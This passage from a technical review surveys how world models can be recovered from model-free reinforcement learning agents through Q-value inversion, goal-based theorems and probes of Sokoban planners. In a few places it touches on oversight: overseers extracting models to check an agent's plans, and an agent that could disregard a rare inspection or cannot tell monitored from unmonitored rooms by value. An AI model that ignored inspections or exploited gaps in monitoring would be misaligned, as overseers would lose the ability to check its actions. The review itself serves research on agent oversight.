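*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) relates this difference to maze experiments that go back to the psychologist Edward Tolman. In a *latent learning* task, an animal explores a maze and only later discovers where the reward is. In a *detour* task, a barrier blocks a route it has already learned. A simple model-free learner needs further experience to adjust to either change. The successor representation can adjust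 to the new reward but not, in general, to the barrier. Animals can sometimes adapt to such changes on the first attempt, so Russek and colleagues propose versions of the successor representation that update M either at the moment of choice or by replaying past experience.

The table also depends on the agent's policy. If a new reward appears in a room that the old policy avoided, M may predict almost no visits there, even if the room is easy to reach.

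But M does contain information about the door. The robot's expected visits to the kitchen must satisfy 0.878 = 0.9 × [P + (1 − P) × 0.878], where P is the probability that the door opens. An observer can solve this equation to recover the transition probability from the table, P = 0.8, although the robot never does this calculation.

### Running the Bellman equation backwards

An observer can sometimes do the same with Q-values. The *Bellman equation* relates the value of an action to its reward and the values of the states that might follow:

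Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The agent normally learns Q-values from the rewards and transitions it experiences. But an observer who knows the Q-values, rewards, discount factor and next-state values can treat the transition probabilities as the unknowns in the Bellman equation.

Suppose an action leads to one of two states, worth 10 and 0. The discount is 0.9, and the action is worth 6.3 more than its immediate reward. If p is the probability of reaching the better state, then

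6.3 = 0.9 × [10p + 0 × (1 − p)]

and p = 0.7. For any two next states worth V₁ and V₂, the solution is

p = [(Q − r)/γ − V₂] / (V₁ − V₂)

If both states are worth 7, the action is worth its reward plus 6.3 whatever the probability p, so the formula for p divides zero by zero. If the states' values are nearly equal, a small error in the Q-value can cause a large error in p. An error of 0.09 changes p by only 0.01 when the states are worth 10 and 0, but by 1, its full range, when they are worth 7.1 and 7.

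In practice, different states often have equal values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward only at the goal. The best achievable value of a state depends only on its distance from the goal, so an observer can tell from the Q-values whether a move brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant places it leads to. A monitored room and an unmonitored one could also have equal values, in which case the Q-values would not show which one a move leads to.

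### Why more goals help

Two rooms that are equally far from one goal are often at different distances from another. If an agent has learned values for both goals, the observer therefore has two equations about the same transition.

In the example of the door with three possible rooms, the kitchen is worth 10 for the first goal, the study 5, the third room 0 and the door 4.5. If the probabilities of reaching the kitchen and the study are k and s, then 10k + 5s = 5. Many probabilities satisfy this equation, including k = 0, s = 1 and k = 0.5, s = 0. Suppose the agent has also learned a second goal, for which the study is worth 10, the other rooms 0 and the door 9. This gives 10s = 10, so s = 1 and k = 0, which means the door always leads to the study.

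Letcher and colleagues apply this idea to *goal-conditioned* agents, which learn Q-values for many goals. They let the reward depend on the next state, so each goal g gives an equation:

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) w_g(s′), where w_g(s′) = r_g(s′) + γ V_g(s′)

Here w_g(s′) is the total worth of reaching s′, including both the immediate reward and what follows. The policy and rewards are known, so the probabilities are the only unknowns. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with exact Q-values and a finite number of states, the following numbers of goals determine them for almost all reward functions:

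| What can follow an action | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|
| One certain next state | 1 |
| Up to N next states, which the observer already knows | N − 1 |
| Up to N next states, which the observer doesn't know | 2N − 1 |
| Any state, with any probabilities | As many as there are states |

One goal is enough in the first case because the observer only has to find the state whose worth matches the Q-value. "Almost all" means that if someone drew the rewards at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting an exception would be zero. Designers don't usually choose rewards that way, and the maze with one rewarded state can be an exception. Adding a small random amount to each state's reward removes the ties.

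When actions have uncertain results, a common design that gives each state its own goal also produces Q-values that determine the transitions, for almost every policy. With only one reward function, even the Q-values for every policy and every discount can't determine the transitions in some environments with four or more states.

In practice, Q-values contain errors, which matter less when states differ more in value. If every action has one certain result and there is one goal, the proof guarantees exact recovery when every Q-value is accurate to within Δ / [2(1 + γm)], where Δ is the smallest difference in value between two states, γ is the discount factor and m is the number of actions. With Δ = 1, γ = 0.9 and four actions, the guarantee allows an error of up to about 0.11 in each Q-value.

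An environment with continuous positions has infinitely many states, so the range of the goals usually matters more than their number. For example, one theorem covers agents that earn a reward for coming within a certain distance of a target. It requires targets throughout the state space and slightly beyond its edges.

### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues introduce *P-learning* to extract a model in practice. Q-learning adjusts values to fit the environment, whereas P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the Bellman equation holds as closely as possible.

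In the example with states worth 10 and 0, suppose the candidate model starts at p = 0.5. It predicts that the action is worth 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 = 4.5 beyond its reward. This prediction is 1.8 too low. P-learning changes p in proportion to both this error and the rate at which the prediction changes with p, which is 9. With a step size of 0.01, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.01 × 9 × 1.8 = 0.662. The next is about 0.693, and the estimates approach 0.7.

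If the two states are worth the same, changing p has no effect on the prediction, so P-learning leaves p at its starting value of 0.5. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for finite tables, P-learning's result depends on the starting guess wherever the Q-values don't determine the model. The method can therefore produce a complete model even when part of it comes from the observer's guess.

P-learning could also produce a detailed but inaccurate model of the world if the agent's Q-values are systematically wrong, because it searches for an environment in which those values would be correct.

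### Recovering models from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested the theory on FourRooms, a grid of 68 cells divided into four rooms connected by narrow openings. They trained agents with a form of Q-learning, recovered a model from each agent, and used each model to plan for two new goals that involved avoiding unsafe cells.

When each move always had the same result, one goal was enough to recover the transitions perfectly. The reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, minus a random amount between 0 and 1 that Letcher and colleagues subtracted in each state to avoid ties. In a windy version, the agent moved in its chosen direction only half the time and was otherwise blown to one side. With four goals, the resulting policies came within about 1 per cent of the best possible return, although the observer also knew that the agent could reach only neighbouring cells. In a third version,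 four cells teleported the agent to a random position in the opposite room. With twenty goals, the return was within about 0.1 per cent of the best, although the theorem guarantees recovery only with 68.

Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, was a harder test because its states are continuous. The agent learned to move the arm's fingertip close to any of four points. Its Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, yet the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. A plausible explanation is that P-learning depends mainly on whether the values are consistent from one step to the next. Q-learning trains for this consistency, which can be good even when the values are inaccurate.

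Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. The policies performed almost as well as the best possible ones on three goals outside the original training:

- moving the fingertip to a point twice as far from the centre as any training goal
- reaching a particular combination of joint angles
- reaching a particular angular velocity at each joint

The velocity goal is the most striking because the agent's rewards had depended only on position. But earning those rewards required moving the arm, and the arm's next position depends on its current velocity, so the network had to take velocity into account to predict returns well.

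The form of the recovered model may have helped, because it predicted each next state as a change from the current one. It initially predicted almost no change, which is a good first guess for a short movement. But that starting point alone could not explain the new policies, since a model that predicts no movement can't be used to plan one.

Across 42 network sizes, agents that earned more reward also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. This is strong evidence of a link in Reacher, but it comes from one environment and one training method.

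In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on four positions and recovered from it a model accurate enough to plan how to reach a target speed, and how to reach the hilltop without going too fast. They trained a second agent on four velocities, and the two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

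The similarity between models extracted from differently trained agents has been taken as evidence that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But if two such agents yield models with nearly the same errors, some of those errors may come from the extraction method or network design they share.

### Where recovery fails

P-learning requires the agent's Q-values, its policy, the discount and the reward function. An outside observer may have none of these for a commercial system. The theory also assumes that the agent can observe the full state, but a robot may be unable to see behind a door, for example. For environments that are both continuous and random, the proofs cover only agents that follow the same policy for every goal. Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large finite environments.

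Their results also leave open whether the agent uses the recovered model. The original Reacher agent never reached a target velocity. The researchers extracted a model from its values and planned with that model to produce a separate policy that reached the target. They describe this as a hidden ability to generalise, but the agent could use that ability only if it could extract the model and plan with it itself.

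Many model-free systems don't learn Q-values. A policy trained by REINFORCE has no values to put into the Bellman equation, so an observer would have to work from its choices, as Richens and colleagues do.

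## Theorems that competence across many goals requires a world model

Several theorems show that a sufficiently capable agent's choices alone, without its value estimates, determine a model of its environment. The theorems differ in what the agent must be able to do and how well it must do it.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result of this kind is the good regulator theorem, Conant and Ashby's claim that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measure steadiness by *entropy*, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcome becomes harder to guess.

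Suppose a house has a heater with two settings. On cold days, the high setting brings the living room to 20 degrees and the low setting to 14. On mild days, high gives 26 degrees and low gives 20. A regulator that chose the setting by coin toss each morning would produce three temperatures. One that always chose high on cold days and low on mild days would produce only 20 degrees, so the entropy of the temperature would be zero. Randomising never achieves lower entropy than the best fixed rule, so the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same weather in the same way.

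Conant and Ashby treated such a rule as a model because each kind of weather has a setting that stands for it. Richens and colleagues object that such a rule may represent very little. If the heater had a third setting that gave 20 degrees in any weather, "always use the third setting" would be a perfect regulator. Even the rule that follows the weather is not a predictive model, because it can't be used to work out that the wrong setting gives 14 or 26 degrees. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) adds that constant policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail when a task needs several coordinated steps.

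### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that must do well on any goal it is given, up to a certain complexity, rather than only keep one outcome steady. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the agent can always see which state it is in and that the transition probabilities never change.

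The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". Its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A *composite goal* can be met in more than one way. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

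The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best achievable probability of success

If the best possible agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

The main theorem is that an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the policy of any such agent, with an error of at most

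|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The theorem makes no assumptions about how anyone trained the agent or what is inside it.

### How a choice reveals a probability

For example, a robot might be able to push a stiff door as often as it likes, where each push opens the door with probability 0.7. An observer gives the robot a composite goal with two branches. The robot can flash a green light and then have the door open *at most* k times in 10 pushes, or flash a red light and then have it open *more than* k times. The robot commits to one branch with its first action, the flash. This goal has a depth of 21, because it consists of one flash, 10 pushes and 10 results.

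The robot can't influence how often the door opens, and it can always find its way back for another push. Its best chance of success on each branch is therefore an ordinary binomial probability:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

The observer repeats the question with increasing values of k. A good robot switches from red to green at k = 7, so the observer estimates (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. The robot never has to touch the door, because the observer needs only the first action the robot would take for each goal.

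With 10 pushes, the estimate is rough because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would make the robot switch at the same point. A less reliable robot may also switch at the wrong point. With a failure rate of 0.1 it must still switch at 7, because at both k = 6 and k = 7 the worse branch is much less likely to succeed than the better one. With a failure rate of 0.4 it could stay with red at k = 7, because red's 0.38 chance of success is just over 60 per cent of the other branch's 0.62. The estimate would then be 0.75.

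Deeper goals give better estimates. For P = 0.7 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 at depth 51 (25 pushes) and about 0.05 at depth 201 (100 pushes). Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true probability at depth 1,801. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs an accurate model to pursue long-horizon goals, even if it often fails at them.

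Richens's theorem recovers the environment's actual transition probabilities, because an agent with badly wrong beliefs would fail at some of the goals. Savage's theorem instead recovers an agent's beliefs from its preferences, whether or not those beliefs are true. For example, a cook who wrongly thinks most eggs are rotten can satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

### Short-sighted agents

At depth 1, the bound requires dividing by zero, so it gives no information. To find out whether this was a weakness of their proof or whether short-sighted agents really don't need a model, Richens and colleagues considered an optimal *myopic* agent, whose goals must all come true immediately after its first action. They prove that its policy places no limits on any individual transition probability.

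Suppose the robot can push the door with its left or right arm, and its goal is to have the door open at the next step. If it uses its left arm, an observer learns that the left arm is at least as likely to work as the right. But the same choice would be optimal if both arms always worked or if neither ever did. The proof generalises this example to an environment where all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal, so no choice can reveal how likely those effects are.

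The myopic agent's choices do contain comparisons between actions. They just don't contain the probabilities that a planner would need to look further ahead.

### A test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount.

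The test used simpler goals than the proof. For the stiff door, one would be "the door opens 10 times in a row, or it sticks k times in a row", again with a first action that commits the agent to one branch. The door opens 10 times in a row with probability about 0.028, sticks twice in a row with probability 0.09, and sticks three times in a row with probability 0.027, so a good agent switches to the opening branch at k = 3. To estimate the probability P that the door opens, the observer subtracts 0.5 from 3 and solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)²·⁵, which gives 0.72.

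All the agents failed completely at some of their goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, and with the deepest goals its mean error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000.

For the best-trained agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, and levelled off at 0.031 from depth 200. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves, because in 10,000 random steps an agent tries each action only about 100 times in each state. An agent that estimates a probability of 0.2 by counting results in 100 tries will be wrong by about 0.03 on average.

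However, these agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit model from experience and used it to choose actions, although the extraction method had access only to those actions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, even from an agent that violates the theorem's assumptions, but it doesn't test whether model-free training produces one. Letcher and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, because they recovered models from the Q-values of agents that learned only values.

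### Agents that choose at random

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, but many trained agents choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that a capable agent must still learn about its environment even if it randomises. The estimates are somewhat worse. For the stiff door with 100 pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.07 instead of 0.05.

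The failure rate must also be below one half. A robot that chose its light by tossing a coin and then pushed the door 10 times would succeed half the time at every value of k. Because no agent's success rate can exceed 100%, this robot's failure rate would be at most one half, even though its choices would give no information about the door.

Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to handle goals with two branches. By comparison, the goal "at most 7 openings in 10 pushes", written as a composite goal, has 968 branches, one for each acceptable order of openings and failures. With this restriction, the number of goals the agent must handle grows exponentially with depth, whereas the number of all possible goals grows doubly exponentially.

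### Average performance

Richens's theorem requires the agent to do well on every goal, which no realistic agent does. Nayebi's theorem requires only low average regret over a set of test goals, where regret is how far the agent's success rate falls below the best achievable rate, as a fraction of that best rate.

Each goal in the argument gives the robot a choice between two branches. At k = 6, the better branch succeeds with probability 0.65 and the worse one with 0.35. If the robot chooses the worse branch 10 per cent of the time, its regret is 0.1 × (0.65 − 0.35)/0.65, or about 0.046. Low regret therefore limits how often the robot can choose the worse branch, except where the two are almost equally likely to succeed and the choice hardly matters. The observer adds up the robot's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all values of k, subtracts a half and divides by the number of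 pushes.

The weaker assumption leads to a weaker guarantee. With 100 tries per transition and an average regret of 0.02, Nayebi's bound on the average error is roughly 0.2. The bound applies only to the average, so the error on a particular transition can be much larger. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and a model could be completely wrong about 20 of them while adding only 0.01 to the average error.

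### What agents must remember

Richens and colleagues left open the case where the agent can't see the full state. Different hidden environments can then produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't isolate a single transition probability. Cifuentes extends the recovery theorem to partially observable environments, though Nayebi points out that the goals in that extension must still be fully observable.

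Nayebi instead considers bets on future observations. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "if you push the door twice, it will be open". The agent bets for or against the result, and the environment carries out the actions for it. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret must usually bet on the more likely side when the probability of the result isn't close to 50%.

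These bets don't always reveal probabilities. Suppose a sealed box contains a ball that is red with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. An agent should bet on red in both, so an observer can't tell the two apart from its bets. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on red and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent prefers betting on red to six of them in the first environment and to nine in the second. The observer's estimates are then exactly 0.6 and 0.9. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error (root mean square) is at most 0.15.

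The same method would work for an event at the next step. If a myopic agent could choose between pushing the door and taking a lottery with known odds, its choices would reveal how likely the door was to open. Richens's myopic agents reveal no probabilities because they only compare actions whose effects are unknown to the observer. How much an agent needs a model therefore depends on how precisely it must predict outcomes to choose among its options, as well as on how far ahead it must look.

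Nayebi also proves that such agents need memory. Suppose a robot passes a green or red sign, then reaches a door from which it can no longer see the sign. The door opens with probability 0.9 if the sign was green and 0.1 if it was red. A robot that does not remember the colour must bet the same way in both cases on whether the door will open, so its average regret on this test will be at least 44 per cent. A robot with lower regret must have some internal record that distinguishes the two cases.

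If a test question has different right answers by day and by night, a low-regret agent must keep track of whether it is day or night. Two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests, and store nothing beyond what those tests require, must divide their histories into the same groups. Nayebi stresses that all these requirements depend on the tests, and no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent a distinction its goals never test.

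### How much one policy reveals

Most systems have a single objective. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much the best policy for one ordinary reward function reveals about the environment. They assume that the observer starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities and treats all environments as equally likely. If there are s states and m actions, learning the optimal policy gives the observer exactly

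s × log₂ m bits

of information. This holds for almost any way of adding up rewards over time, as long as the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere.

In the proof, an agent always chooses the same action in the same state, so with m actions and s states it has mˢ possible policies. Almost every environment has exactly one best policy. Each policy is best in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mˢ of the original set.

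For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full transition function has 1,900 free numbers, so recording each to just one bit of precision would take about 40 times as much information. A policy of this kind can be written down in about 46 bits, so it can't carry more information than that about anything, and the theorem shows that all of the information it carries is about the environment.

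This helps explain the result about myopic agents. Harwood and colleagues' formula also applies to an agent that maximises reward over one step, provided it could start in any state. Learning that the left arm is better rules out half of all environments, but in the remaining half, the probability that the left arm opens the door could still be almost anything.

The result covers only optimal, deterministic policies without memory, and Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies to future work. Their assumption that all environments are equally likely also matters, since an observer who already knew a lot about doors would learn less from watching a robot use one. However, they show that any prior works if it treats the actions symmetrically.

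### Causal models

Knowing what actions do differs from knowing how the environment works. According to Richens and colleagues, the earlier *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must learn a causal model to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment.

Pursuing new goals in the same environment requires less causal knowledge than adapting to changes in it. Suppose a robot's state includes whether a corridor lamp is on and whether a light sensor reads "bright", and the two always change together. The robot can plan perfectly with the joint probabilities, without knowing whether the lamp affects the sensor or the sensor affects the lamp. But if somebody covers the sensor, the robot must know which causes which to predict what will happen to the lamp.

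An observer also can't always recover what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Nayebi illustrates this with two environments that work like the following machines. Each has two buttons and a lamp that lights half the time, whichever button someone presses. In the first machine, a hidden coin toss alone decides whether the lamp lights. In the second, the left button lights the lamp on heads and the right button lights it on tails. If someone presses the left button and the lamp lights, pressing the right button instead would have lit it in the first machine but not in the second. An agent could have a perfect transition function and still not know which machine it was using.

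Nayebi cites a 2026 paper by Khetarpal and colleagues, *Affordances enable partial world modeling with LLMs*, as another extension of Richens's work to recovering models in fully observed environments.

### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their conclusion allows for model-free training to produce a general agent, but that agent's policy would determine a model of the environment. They argue that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods, because nobody can avoid the difficulty of learning a model. But one practical motivation remains, because the designer of a model-free system doesn't have to decide what form the model should take.

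How widely the conclusion applies depends on what counts as a general agent. In the theorem, a general agent is one that does well on goals like "at most 7 openings in 10 pushes". Choosing between such goals is almost the same as stating a probability, so it is not very surprising that the agent's choices reveal one. Harwood and colleagues, who make the clearest published criticism of this assumption, say that the goals feel unnatural and that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities.

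A small error in an estimate can also greatly reduce the chance of achieving these goals. Someone who thought the stiff door opened four times in five would bet on more than 75 openings in 100 pushes. She would succeed about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the opposite bet. Yet her mistake would make little difference to how well she used the door. So a person or machine could be highly capable in the ordinary sense and still fall far short of the theorem's standard.

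Richens and colleagues defend their choice of goals, which they express in linear temporal logic. This formal language is commonly used to give robots instructions, and some existing agents can follow new instructions written in it. Their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and they think many other sets would work. Letcher and colleagues' Q-value results support this, since they recovered accurate models from agents trained on a few ordinary goals. But they used the agents' value estimates, which contain more information than the agents' choices.

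Ordinary decisions also depend on probabilities. The maintenance robot should attempt a repair if that is more likely to succeed than finding an engineer. From a single decision, an observer can infer only which option the agent treats as more likely to succeed, but thousands of varied good decisions would let the observer estimate the underlying probabilities much more precisely. Broad practical competence therefore plausibly requires a fairly good model, although the theorem doesn't prove this.

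Another assumption is that the agent must commit itself before learning anything about the task. In the door example, the robot must choose a light with its first action. If it could push the door 20 times before choosing, it could do well without knowing anything about the door in advance. This is close to Brooks's advice to consult the world instead of a stored description. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will need to learn as they go in domains nobody can model beforehand. Such an agent might begin without a model of a particular door, but it would still have to gather predictive information about the door during the task.

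The theorem also assumes a forgiving environment. The robot can always return to the door, and it can take a million steps to get there because the goals have no deadline. A real robot might drive off the top of a staircase and never return. Richens and colleagues expect the demands on an agent to be even greater in more realistic environments, which seems reasonable, but their proof doesn't cover those environments.

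The theorem doesn't apply to a system trained for one narrow task. For the original cleaning robot, pushing the kitchen door is better than docking whenever the door opens more than about 2.4 per cent of the time. Although the robot's policy is optimal, an observer can learn from it only that the door opens more often than that. A narrow system might still contain a detailed model, but its success wouldn't prove that it does.

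Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show whether the agent plans with the model. Richens and colleagues point out that the network's activations must encode the model, since the policy is calculated from them. But the encoding could be indirect. For example, a table that listed the right light for each value of k would contain an estimate of the door's probability, spread over 11 entries, and the robot could follow the table without ever calculating that estimate.

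A table like this is possible for a small set of test goals. It becomes much less plausible as the range of goals grows, because the number of composite goals soon exceeds what a network could memorise. An agent that handled them all well would need a compact way to work out the answers, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This argument makes a world model plausible, but only examining the network could confirm that it has one.

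People could use the extracted model even if the agent didn't. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract a model from any sufficiently capable agent without access to its weights, even if the agent understood its environment better than they did, and use the model to check whether the agent's plans were safe. The model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when overseers would need it most. The method would first need to become far more efficient, because it currently requires separate queries about every possible transition.

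The extracted model would be least reliable about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each try, it is more likely never to happen than to happen at least once in a series of fewer than 69 tries. A perfect agent would therefore answer the observer's questions about such a series as if the event were impossible. With a failure rate of 0.1 and 100 tries, the theorem allows an error of slightly more than 0.01, which is more than the event's probability. Reducing the maximum error to a tenth of that probability would require goals with a depth of about 22,000.

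Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may never learn some unlikely transitions. This is easier because the failure rate depends only on how often the agent fails, not on how serious the failures are. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 could ignore an event with a one-in-100 chance of happening, such as an inspection, even if the event always ruined its goal, as long as the goal exposed the agent to that chance no more than ten times.

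## What is found inside networks trained without a model

An observer can calculate a world model from a sufficiently capable agent's choices, but this doesn't show how the agent makes those choices. To find out whether a network predicts anything internally, researchers have to examine its activations and weights, mainly with probes and interventions.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple function fitted to a network's recorded activations to estimate a quantity from them. When there are several possible answers, a linear probe scores each one and picks the one with the highest score.

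Suppose the cleaning robot's network has two activations, 0.5 and 0.2, and the score for "the robot will go to the kitchen" has weights 2 and −1. The score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Those activations may only correlate with whatever drives the behaviour. The probe may also have computed the information itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw input. Li and colleagues use this test to decide whether a model is "learned".

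In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes too. The simplest method adds the probe's weights to the activations. In the example, this changes the activations to 2.5 and −0.8 and raises the score to 5.8. If the robot now heads for the kitchen, those activations influence its choice. Another method makes the smallest change that brings the score to a chosen level. To reach a score of 3, it would change the activations to 1.38 and −0.24.

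Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change may alter behaviour just by breaking the network. The evidence is convincing only if the behaviour changes in the predicted direction, and does so more often than after random changes of a similar size.

### Signs of planning in Sokoban

Researchers have used both methods most thoroughly on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

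In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels with four boxes. Their recurrent network, DRC, has a memory arranged as a grid that matches the board. In the standard version, each of three layers stores 32 maps of the board, called *channels*. The network runs all three layers three times before each move.

The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 for each box it took off a target and a small amount for every step. A critic learned to predict the return, but no component learned to predict the next board.

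After a billion steps, the agent solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. In the same tests, a recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory solved 74 per cent, and I2A, an agent with an explicit world model, solved 84 per cent. I2A's developers had reported 90 per cent under somewhat different training conditions.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and improve when it has more time to think. The DRC agent did all three:

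- On levels with seven boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent.
- With 10,000 training levels instead of 900,000, its success rate was only 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels.
- When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels. A plain recurrent network gained nothing.

This evidence is suggestive, but behaviour alone could not rule out the possibility that the network uses a large collection of learned rules, which might also need several rounds of computation to choose a move.

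### Decoding plans and altering them

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps and looked for plans in its memory. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The answer to each question is one of the four directions or "never". It depends on what the agent does later, so a probe that predicts it correctly is decoding the agent's future behaviour from its present activations.

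For each question, the simplest probe had 160 weights and used only the 32 activations at the square in question. It did far better than a probe trained on the raw board. Adding the activations at neighbouring squares barely helped, so most of the information about a square seems to be stored at that square.

The agent never touches most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Researchers therefore use the *F1 score*, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested similar probes on hard levels, using a DRC agent trained for 2 billion steps. The F1 score was 86 per cent for box directions and 72 per cent for the agent's own directions. The box probe identified at least 90 per cent of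 moves 50 steps before they happened.

Together, the decoded directions form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found that these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, and that the agent sometimes replaced a short but blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded routes came to match its later moves more closely.

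To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's "never" weights to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran 200 levels of each type and compared trained probes with random ones of similar size:

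| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes had standard deviations of up to 38 points, but the trained probes were consistently better. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, as expected if the intervention had changed the plan and not just the next move.

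These levels were handmade and fairly simple. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found a weaker effect. They tried to redirect a box at about 24,000 moments of play and succeeded 49 per cent of the time. The rate was 82.5 per cent when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions. The agent tended not to follow the change when it would have left a box stuck against a wall.

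The probe for the agent's own direction shows why interventions matter. It had an F1 score of 72 per cent, but changing the activations it read altered the agent's move as intended only 7 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent by the more generous count. Later work suggests that these activations affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

### Pacing before a push

The trained agent also gave itself extra thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walked in a loop and returned to where it started without touching a box, although each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Most of these loops began in the first five steps of a level.

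The researchers compared the loops with other moments equally far into a level. The decoded plan had an F1 score of 51 per cent at the start of a loop, compared with 68 per cent at the other moments, and it then improved 60 per cent faster. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early loops. When the researchers trained new agents with an option to do nothing for a small penalty, the agents replaced much of their pacing with waiting.

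Extra time seems to help mainly by keeping the agent from pushing boxes too soon. In levels that the agent solved only after waiting six steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

The agent may be stalling without detecting that it is. A probe for whether it was in a loop had an F1 score of only 31 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for always answering yes. Training could have favoured moving in circles whenever no route had become strong enough to act on.

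### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The plan can be read without probes because individual channels represent it. For example, high activation at a square in a "push right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. The paper classifies 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*.

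Suppose a box is in column 3 of a row and its target is in column 6. The network builds the route as follows:

1. It activates the "push right" channel at column 3, where the box is, and at column 5, next to the target.
2. Its weights spread the activation one square forwards from the box and one square backwards from the target. Both reach column 4, which completes the route.
3. If there is a wall in column 4, the network puts negative activation there. This spreads back along the route and weakens it, so another route can replace it.
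4. If two routes start from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

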